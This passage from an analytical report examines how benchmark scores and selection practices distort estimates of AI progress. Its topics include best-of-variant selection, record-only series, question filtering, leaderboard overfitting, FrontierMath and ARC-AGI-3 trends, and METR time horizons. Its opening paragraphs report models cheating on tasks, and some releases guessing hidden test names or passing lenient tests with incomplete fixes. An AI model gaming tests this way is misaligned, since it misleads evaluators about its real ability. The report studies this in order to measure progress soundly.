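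METR's usual rule is still the most sensible for a series, because it doesn't reward finding loopholes. But the series then measures how often a model solves tasks within the rules, which depends on its tendency to cheat as well as its ability. If one release cheats more than its predecessor, its horizon could fall even though its ability has grown. METR also thinks prompt wording affects how often models cheat, so the wording has to stay the same too.

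When cheating is rare, it affects top scores much more than averages. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main set of 312 runs, ten broke the rules on data use, including the seven with the highest scores. Removing those ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the spread between the average scores.

### Small gains near a ceiling

Flawed tasks can produce a gain even when everything else stays the same. OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The true share could be higher, because the software engineers and AI agents who reviewed the benchmark covered only 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. The two groups differed most on how often the main problem was tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose this problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

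Suppose two releases are equally good on the 510 or so sound tasks, and the new one passes 15 more of the 220 broken ones. Its score rises by 2 points. It may have become better at guessing the names that hidden tests require, or its incomplete fixes may happen to satisfy the lenient tests. This can happen at any score, but it matters most near the ceiling, where few sound tasks are left to solve. If the older release already solves 98% of the sound tasks, only about ten remain, so at least 5 of any 15 newly passed tasks must be broken. Repeating the runs doesn't correct for this, because a release that has learned to guess the names will guess them every time.

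In a paired comparison, testers can check a gain by auditing only the tasks whose results changed, because the difference comes entirely from them. In the example of 80% against 83%, there are 55 such tasks, 35 newly solved and 20 newly failed. If reviewers who don't know which release solved which task found that 17 of the newly solved tasks and 2 of the newly failed ones were broken, 18 of each would remain, and the newer release would show no gain on sound tasks.

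### A like-for-like comparison

1. Before seeing any results, choose the items and the version of the test, and write down the harness, the prompts, the limits on tokens, time and memory, and how to score cheating, refusals and technical failures.
2. Run the old release again alongside the new one. Its published score won't do unless every one of these settings matches. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, so it is best to alternate the two releases over several days.
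3. Use the formula for the detectable gain to decide on the number of tasks and runs. If the test is too small to detect the gain that matters, use a larger one or combine several.
4. Repeat attempts that failed for technical reasons, by the same rule for both releases, and report how many there were.
5. Average each release's runs on each task, subtract the old average from the new one, and give the mean difference with a 95% interval. Use clustered standard errors if tasks come in groups.
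6. Have reviewers check the tasks that changed most without telling them which release did better. Report the difference again without the broken ones.
7. If the new release depends on features that the harness lacks, run both releases in a second harness and report the results separately.

Developers sometimes withdraw old models, which makes the second step impossible. Testers should therefore keep the task-by-task results and full settings of every run, so they can at least repeat the old conditions with the new release.

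Even a careful comparison of two neighbouring releases gives only an imprecise halving time. In the earlier example, where error fell from 20% to 17% over six months, the 95% interval for the halving time was 13 months to 70 years. If half of the variance came from run-to-run luck, five runs of each release would narrow that interval to roughly 15 months to 9 years. Comparing releases that are further apart helps more. If the error rate on the same 500 tasks falls from 20% to 10% in two years, with 60 tasks newly solved and 10 newly failed, a single run of each release gives a halving time of 24 months, with an interval of 18 to 36 months.

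## How does selection distort the trend?

Even when every release gets a like-for-like test, someone has to choose which models, runs, tests and questions go into the series. Random errors partly cancel out over many releases, but when those choices depend on the scores, the errors they introduce are mostly in the same direction and don't cancel.

### The best of several variants

Developers usually finish with several variants of a new model and release one. If they pick the variant with the best score, they are partly selecting for luck. Suppose every variant has a true accuracy of 80% and attempts 500 tasks, which gives a standard error of 1.79 points. The best score among 10 variants will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.8 points, above the true accuracy.

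| Variants tested | Average lead of the best, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 |

These figures assume that each variant's luck is independent, but variants share some luck on a fixed test. By Wang's rule of thumb, the luck they don't share is about 1.3 points, so the best of 10 gains 2.0 points instead of 2.8. In the earlier comparison of two releases, error fell from 20% to 17% in six months, a halving time of 26 months. If the developer of the newer model reported the best of 10 such variants, the 17% would look like 15%, and the halving time would appear to be 15 months.

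Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the variants' true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ and the luck in their scores has a standard deviation of σ, the genuine share of the lead is on average τ²/(τ² + σ²). With τ at 1 point and σ at 1.3 points, the highest-scoring of 10 variants leads the average variant by 2.5 points, of which 0.9 are genuine.

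There is a dispute about how large this effect gets on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few developers could test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on the separate leaderboard for images. The paper's conference abstract adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

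Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. They also simulated the gain from private testing, but they report it as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

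Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants. It estimates the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It says its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can use it.

Arena's estimate is plausible if the variants differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score roughly 14 points above their average. For the best of 10 variants to lead by 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points, which could only come from real differences in quality or from very few votes. Arena says the 17-point gap between the identical copies is noise too, and their overlapping confidence intervals support this. But a developer allowed to publish the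 higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

Arena also argues that it is good to help developers find their best model, and that the bias fades as new users vote. If a variant won on 3,000 votes and then collects 3,000 more, the part of its lead due to luck halves. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Singh and colleagues want stricter rules, under which every submitted score stays public and each developer may test only a few variants at once, for example three.

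Private testing also gives developers more user prompts to train on, an advantage that fresh votes don't remove. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

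Selection distorts the trend mainly when the number of variants changes between releases. If every developer always picks the best of 10, all scores are too high by a similar amount and the slope is nearly right. Going from 1 variant to 10 causes a one-time rise of 1.54 standard errors in the scores, and going from 10 to 100 adds another 0.97. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing the variant on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. Rerunning the chosen variant on the same tasks removes only part of the luck in its score.

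### Record-setters only

A frontier series includes only releases that beat every earlier score, which amounts to picking the best of several. Suppose ten releases come out in a year, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and luck shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. On average, about three releases will set a record, counting the first, and the record will end the year at 82%. Someone who plots only the records will see the error rate fall from 20% to 18%, a halving time of about seven years, even though true accuracy hasn't improved. With 40 releases, the record reaches 82.7% and the halving time drops below five years.

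If each release improves on the last by much more than the noise, nearly every release sets a record, so keeping only the records hardly changes the trend. The distortion is largest when progress is slow, so a series of records is least reliable for detecting a plateau.

More frequent releases can make the trend look faster even without noise. If ability in the laboratories rises steadily and a new model comes out every six months, the best available model is on average three months behind the laboratories. With monthly releases, it is half a month behind. A year in which developers switch to monthly releases can therefore show 14.5 months of progress, because the average lag shrinks by 2.5 months. Users do get better models sooner, but the gain happens only once, so extrapolating it would overstate future progress. A curve fitted to one point per release also gives more weight to periods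 with many releases.

When Epoch AI compared curves in April 2026, it prepared its data in four ways: record-setting models at their release dates; the mainline numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the current record repeated each day until a new one was set; and daily values interpolated linearly between records. Its main conclusions were the same with all four.

Using all mainline releases avoids the bias of picking only the best scores, which are partly luck. A disappointing model stays in the series and reduces the measured progress. But developers see a model's scores before they decide whether to call it a new generation or a minor update, so their choice of name can reintroduce some selection. The rule also leaves out other companies, so it would miss a record set by DeepSeek or xAI.

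Daily interpolation corrects for release frequency. If the record is 80% in January and 84% in July, the interpolated value for April is about 82%, however many models came out in between. Interpolation doesn't remove the luck in record scores, because both ends of each line are records. The series also ends at the latest record until a new model beats it, so a stall at the end doesn't show unless the analyst carries the last record forward. A year of daily values built from three records contains only three measurements, so error bars that treat the daily values as independent are far too narrow.

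The mainline series is the better default for estimating how fast models improve. Interpolation suits questions about the best model publicly available on a given date. In both cases, testers should retest the record-holders.

### Developers choose the tests

Many published series use scores from developers' own announcements, and developers keep changing which tests they report. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025.

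If developers highlight the tests on which a model improved most, reported progress will look faster than it is. Suppose a new release gains an average of 5 points over 20 tests, with a standard deviation of 4 points between tests. An announcement that shows only the ten best results will report an average gain of about 8 points, even if every score is accurate. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs and found that most agreed closely. Invented or inflated scores therefore seem to be rare, but the comparison can't show whether developers chose favorable tests.

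Developers may also drop a test for innocent reasons. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MATH-500 or on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Saturation is one possible reason, since several frontier models had already passed 90% on MMLU, but cost or marketing could also explain the omission. Omissions like this are likely to make progress look too slow. When developers stop reporting a test for their strongest models, the best reported score stays the same, and readers who don't know why see a plateau.

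*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs that developers tune their models to certain benchmarks or report scores strategically. It estimated models' general capability from nine benchmarks that it classed as optimised for, and again from ten others. The estimates did not differ significantly, with an average p-value of 0.22. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate bias.

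The remedy is for an independent tester to run the same tests on every release, whether or not the developer reports them. Where that is impossible, a comparison of two releases should use every test for which both have scores and list the tests left out. Filling the gaps with a combined index is safe only if the scores are not missing because they were low.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

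Test makers want hard questions, so they often run drafts through current models and keep the ones the models get wrong. This lowers those models' scores because it removes questions they reliably solve and keeps some they missed only by chance. Suppose model A always solves 400 of 1,000 draft questions, never solves another 400, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 200. On one run it gets 500 wrong, the 400 it can't do and 100 of the uncertain ones, and those 500 become the benchmark.

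A scored 0% on the run used to choose the questions. When testers run it again, it solves about half of the 100 uncertain questions and scores 10%. This is regression to the mean, in which a result picked for being extreme tends to be less extreme the next time. A new release with the same ability would also score 10%.

The second effect comes from A's particular weaknesses. Suppose a new model B also solves half of the 1,000 drafts, but not the same ones. It always solves 300 of the 400 that A always solves and 100 of the 400 that A never solves, and it has an even chance on each of the same 200 uncertain drafts. On the benchmark, B solves those 100 plus about half of the uncertain drafts, and scores 30%. Going from A to B looks like a threefold improvement, or 1.35 in log-odds, although the two models are equally good on the full set of drafts.

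*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, used a filter of this kind. Contributors' questions were tested on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question passed only if every model got it wrong, except that one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

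On the finished benchmark, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. *Humanity's Last Exam* says these scores are low "partially by design" and warns against reading small rises near zero as progress. On the text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8% and the newer o3-mini, which was not used to filter the questions, scored 13.4%. Some of that gain may be due to the filter, but measuring how much would require both models' results on the rejected questions. The filter seems to have lowered the scores of other models too, since Grok 2 was not used in filtering and scored only 3.2%.

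Older experiments separate the two effects better. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language tests with each of 18 models. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the questions left after filtering with the strongest model. Models built on the same base as the filter model lost the most. The ranking of the others also changed with the choice of filter model, partly because filtering left their scores so close together.

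The same filter also raises the share of flawed questions, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of the drafts have a wrong key and a model solves 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 drafts, the filter keeps the 5 flawed ones and 19 sound ones, so 21% of the benchmark is flawed. Phang and colleagues found that filtering favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, experts disagreed with the published answer to an estimated 15.4% of the public questions, although disagreement doesn't always mean that the key is wrong. A filtered test can therefore make progress look too fast at first, as later models solve sound questions that the filtering model missed, and too slow later, as they approach the error floor.

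The simplest remedy is to leave the filter models out of the series and start with the first release that had no part in choosing the questions. Close relatives of the filter models may still score too low. Test makers can avoid the problem by choosing questions according to how many people solve them, or measure it by keeping a random sample of unfiltered questions and running every release on both sets.

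### Many scores from one hidden set

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses the example of a contestant who knows nothing about the subject to show how much repeated scoring can reveal about a hidden test. The contestant answers yes-or-no questions and can submit answers as often as they like.

1. The contestant submits many sheets of random answers. Each scores close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below.
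2. They throw away every sheet that scored below 50%. The remaining sheets agree with the hidden key a little more often than chance.
3. For each question, they take the majority answer among the remaining sheets and submit the result.

A slight tendency towards the right answer is too small to notice on a single sheet but adds up over hundreds. With 500 random sheets and 4,000 questions, the final submission should score about 58%. It would score 50% on new questions, because the contestant has learned only about this set. The false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions, so a hundred times as many submissions make it ten times as large.

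AI developers are unlikely to submit random answers, but tuning a model to its leaderboard score works in a similar way and makes progress on the hidden set look faster than it is.

In Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the organiser compares each new submission's error rate with the contestant's best so far. If the new rate is lower by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score. With a margin of 1 point, a contestant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many times they submit, and learns almost nothing from the other replies. The organiser can also set the margin automatically, at one standard error of the paired difference between the two submissions.

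In a simulated attack with random answers, the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth while those of an ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on photo quality, where it hardly changed the ranking. That competition had little overfitting to begin with.

The protection weakens if one contestant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder is also a poor source for a trend because it publishes only improvements, so its published scores are all records. An organiser who wants both protection and a trend can keep every score private until the hidden set is retired, then publish them all.

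### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers against the same public tests. To check how much of the progress was real, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt two of the tests, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new photographs from the original sources and had people label them by the original procedure.

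On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. Later models lost fewer points than earlier ones, whereas overfitting to the old tests should have made them lose more. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting was an unlikely explanation for the fall.

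This argument depends somewhat on the unit. The table compares AlexNet, an early neural network, with the model that led on the original test.

| | Original ImageNet test | Rebuilt test |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| Leading model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| Gain in points | 26.4 | 28.2 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Cut in error | 61% | 50% |

In log-odds, the later model lost slightly more than AlexNet did. A little overfitting could explain the difference, as could a few more ambiguous images in the rebuilt test. Either way, more than 90% of the progress in log-odds carried over to new images.

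Most of the fall in accuracy was itself a selection effect. To match the difficulty of the old images, Recht and colleagues had chosen new ones by the share of annotators who agreed with the label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that this share was a noisy estimate from a small group of annotators. The pool of new photographs probably contained many poor examples, and some were chosen because their annotators happened to be generous.

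When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new annotators, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference reduced the unexplained fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6. The same can happen to a sealed replica of a language test if its writers use a noisy measure to match difficulty and choose from harder drafts.

The ImageNet result is reassuring about repeated scoring but shouldn't be generalized too far. Blum and Hardt suggest that tuning often does little harm partly because researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder's rule. A developer who runs thousands of automated experiments against the same test gets much more information from it.

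### Fixing the series in advance

Most of these distortions need someone to make a choice after seeing the scores, so the best protection is to write down the choices first. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends something similar for chemical and biological risks. It asks developers to publish in advance which test results would point to a substantially higher risk, while leaving them free to revise their interpretation later. A series for measuring progress needs firmer rules:

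| What to fix | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Releases | Every new numbered general-purpose model from six named developers, tested within 30 days of release |
| Variant | The default version that customers get, at its highest reasoning setting |
| Tests | Five named benchmarks in fixed versions, all published for every release |
| Questions | No model in the series took part in choosing them |
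| Runs | Five per release, reported as an average |
| Access to scores | No developer learns a score on the hidden set before publication |
| Missing results | Listed with the reason, and never filled with the developer's own score |
| Calculation | Halving time and change in log-odds, for a stated range of error floors |
| Period | Start date, end date and dates of any interim analysis |

The rules must also specify when a saturated test leaves the series and how its replacement joins. For example, a test could leave once models from three developers have answered 95% of its sound questions correctly, and the tester could run at least five releases on both tests to link their scales. If the tester decides on a replacement only after a disappointing result, the new test is also a product of selection.

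Someone studying past releases can't set the selection rules before the scores are known. They can still choose releases by name and date, use every test that covers the whole period, and publish the result under several reasonable selection rules. If the error rate's halving time is 10 months for record-setting releases and 16 months for all mainline releases, a forecast should cover that whole range.

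## How fast have error rates fallen?

Scores are least exposed to leaks and selective reporting when an outsider runs a private test on each new release. On two such tests, the best score rose from near zero to well over half the maximum, in about six months on ARC-AGI-3 and about fourteen months on FrontierMath Tier 4.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that require no language or outside knowledge. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the best models scored below 1%. The best score with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which allows like-for-like comparisons, changed as follows.

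| | Model | Score | Distance from 100% | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 99.5 points | −5.29 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 69.8 points | −0.84 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 37.3 points | 0.52 |

This score is probably close to the share of games solved, although it also depends on how many actions a model takes. ARC Prize reports that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually takes about as many actions as people do, so most of the lost points should come from games the model didn't understand.

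The error rate's halving time was about eight months over the first step and six weeks over the second. Measured in log-odds, the pace of improvement hardly changed, at 1.1 a month and then 1.0. The first halving time is long only because the models' accuracy started close to zero.

Progress was less steady than three points suggest. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, both below the March record. This surprised the blogger ddxgz, because both models had improved on many other benchmarks. Nearly all of the rise to 30% therefore came after those two releases, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 7.8% in between. The starting point is also uncertain in log-odds, because the gap between 0.18% and 0.50% is only a third of a percentage point but equals 1.0 in log-odds, about as much as a month of later progress.

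The size of the last step, from Claude Opus 5 to Astra, depends on how much reasoning Astra does. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings, and in the Standard harness its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. That range is 2.1 in log-odds, compared with a gain of 1.4 from Opus 5's best score to Astra's. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6%, which is only 0.4 in log-odds above Opus 5's best. Maximum-effort scores therefore show how fast the best available performance is improving, but someone who runs Astra at a cheaper setting may see much less improvement.

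### FrontierMath Tier 4

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025 and 48% in May 2026. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, a figure that Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* also gives. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.86 over the first ten months, or 0.29 a month, and by 3.79 over the next four, or 0.95 a month. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the monthly gain more than tripled.

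But the first two scores come from the original test and the third from a corrected one. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath with corrections to 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4. It also removed five problems from Tiers 1–3, leaving 295, and seven from Tier 4, leaving 43.

Some of these flaws had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Epoch AI had already found two such Tier 4 problems in January 2026. In one, the grading program had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. The other had an error in its statement. After Epoch AI fixed it and reran the better models, GPT-5.2 Pro and one other version of GPT-5.2 solved it. A public sample problem was also misprinted, and several models correctly solved the misprinted version, so their answer didn't match the key.

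According to Epoch AI, 40% of the problems in the original Tier 4 were flawed, so a model could score at most 60%. Dividing the old scores by 0.6 gives the share of sound problems that the models solved.

| | July 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 5% | 48% | 97.6% |
| Share of sound problems | 8% | 80% | 97.6% |
| Log-odds of published score | −2.94 | −0.08 | 3.71 |
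| Log-odds on sound problems | −2.40 | 1.39 | 3.71 |

On sound problems, the pace rises only from 0.38 to 0.58 a month. By May, the best system was solving about four fifths of the solvable problems, although by its published score half of the test was left. The correction changes the halving times even more. The halving time falls from 11.5 months to 0.9 on published scores, but from 4.6 months to 1.3 on sound problems.

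Dividing by 0.6 assumes that no system earned a point on a flawed problem. This is plausible, because a model has to submit a specific answer, often a whole number, and would rarely match an incorrect answer key by luck. If two of the 23 or so points in May did come from flawed problems, the share of sound problems solved was 72%, and the two rates change somewhat, to 0.34 and 0.68 a month.

Even the remaining increase, from 0.38 to 0.58 a month, may not be real. A score of 97.6% on the 41 private problems means one wrong answer. With two wrong answers, the score would have been 95.1% and the second rate 0.40 a month, nearly the same as the first. The evidence that progress on Tier 4 sped up in 2026 therefore depends on one problem.

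The three scores also come from different kinds of system. A system that coordinates many attempts by a model can outscore the same model working alone, so some of the difference between scores may come from the software around the model. When Epoch AI itself tested single models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, GPT-5.2 Pro 31% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38% on the original test, or roughly 32%, 52% and 63% of the sound problems. These scores suggest a fairly continuous rise up to May.

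Other factors also affect the first and last scores in the series. Models tested in July 2025 had a tenth of the token budget given to later models, which may have lowered the first score. The seven deleted problems may have been harder or easier than the rest. OpenAI, which made Astra, has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Running the best system from May on the corrected problems would show how much the change of test contributed to the fall in error rate.

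### Joining many tests into one series

A test separates models well only while their scores are between about 5% and 95%, a range of 5.9 in log-odds. If scores rise by 0.4 a month in log-odds, models cross this range in 15 months, and at the pace seen on ARC-AGI-3 they cross it in less than six. A series that covers several years therefore has to combine several tests.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes how Epoch AI does this for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that the score of a model on a benchmark is

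score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a score between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. A steep slope means that scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability, as they do when all the questions are about equally hard.

An invented example shows how the joining works. Both tests have a slope of 2, and the newer one is harder.

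| | Old test, D = 0 | New test, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model W, C = −0.5 | 27% | not run |
| Model X, C = 1 | 88% | 12% |
| Model Y, C = 2 | 98% | 50% |
| Model Z, C = 3 | not run | 88% |

Models X and Y took both tests, and both scored 4 lower in log-odds on the new one. With a slope of 2, this means the new test is 2 units harder. That is enough to place W and Z on the same scale, 3.5 units apart, although they have no test in common. X and Y serve as anchors, like the old models that testers rerun on new batches of dated tasks.

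The capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes are all unknown, so a program searches for the values that best fit the observed scores. Many sets of values fit equally well, because the predicted scores stay the same if every C and D increases by 1, or if every slope is doubled and every C and D is halved. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

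*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated capability from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations. The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This average combines slower progress before April 2024 with faster progress afterward.

This rate implies shorter halving times for benchmarks with steeper slopes. On a benchmark with slope α, log-odds rise by 0.55α a year, so once scores are high the error rate halves every ln 2/(0.55α) years. That is 15 months for WinoGrande and 3 months for a test with a slope of 5. The average pace on Tier 4's sound problems, 0.44 log-odds a month, would correspond to a slope of roughly 10. A test's error rate can therefore halve quickly because its questions are similar in difficulty, even if models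 haven't improved unusually fast.

Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale and estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on it since September 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart on that scale and 1.05 units apart in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, so 14 points is roughly 0.6 units, which is within the earlier interval. Individual developers may differ from the average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's version of the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

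### What goes into the index

The ECI now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, most of which are not private.

| Source of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own runs | 13 | FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified |
| Other organisations' leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, WinoGrande |

When Epoch AI runs a benchmark, the test conditions are consistent, but the questions may still be public. GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified are public, as are GSM8K and OpenBookQA in the developer-reported group. Some models have memorised parts of these tests. FrontierMath and the semi-private ARC-AGI sets are the main exceptions. ARC-AGI-3 is not among the 59 benchmarks.

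The index is therefore not a held-out measure. Contamination would not change the trend if it inflated all models' public scores equally, but if newer models have seen more of the public tests, the index rises too fast. Epoch AI also uses each model's highest score across reasoning settings and providers, which captures the upper end of what the model can do but favours models tested in more ways.

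There are errors in the other direction too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because hardly any model has done well on them yet. The weighting is also partly arbitrary, since a benchmark counts twice if someone splits it in two and enters both halves.

These weaknesses matter less for ranking models than for measuring how fast they improve. Refitting the index using only private tests could give a cleaner estimate of that speed, but few benchmarks would remain, and each needs enough models in common with the others.

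### METR's time horizons

METR built its long series differently. It rates the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people take to do it, so the scale doesn't depend on the models' own scores. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. They collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and security. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones was an eight-hour job of making a program for testing trading strategies run faster.
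2. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's length. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length.
3. They ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to task length, and read off the length at which the chance is 50%.

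The curve is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same shape as the one for the ECI, with human working time taking the place of benchmark difficulty.

Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A factor of 5 implies a β of about 0.86. For a task of length t much shorter than the 50% horizon h, the error rate is close to (t/h)^β, so each doubling of h divides it by 2^0.86, or about 1.8. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the error rate on short tasks halves about every eight months. This assumes the curve is accurate at high success rates, and Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

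The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in early 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) updated its estimates with Time Horizon 1.1, which uses more tasks and new testing software. The doubling time depends heavily on the period measured.

| Models released | Version | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) |
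| 2024 only | Original | 143 days |
| 2019 onwards | Time Horizon 1.1 | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days |

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 110 days, while doubling every 89 days would mean 17-fold growth a year, so seemingly small disagreements about the doubling time quickly lead to very different forecasts.

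In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which cut the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling. The 2024 trend covers nearly eight doublings, so the correction would lengthen the trend's doubling time only from 89 days to about 93.

#### How far to trust the doubling times

A doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon because many measurement errors affect all models alike. When METR had people fix real issues in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Using the maintainers' times would shorten every horizon, but the doubling time wouldn't change if contractors were slower by the same factor on short and long tasks.

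ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by reanalysing METR's data with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. Every variant of the analysis changed the doubling times by less than 10%. The horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the longest tasks to its best people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the horizon has grown faster than METR's figures show.

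Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, identifies a problem that affects the doubling times. He used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a human takes. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, requires a much larger improvement.

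The best models crossed most of that flat stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's January table, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 60 minutes, in early 2025. Some of the fast growth in that period may therefore have required little improvement in the models. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since then, because outside it Fithian found a relation close to the one METR assumes.

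#### The top of the task suite

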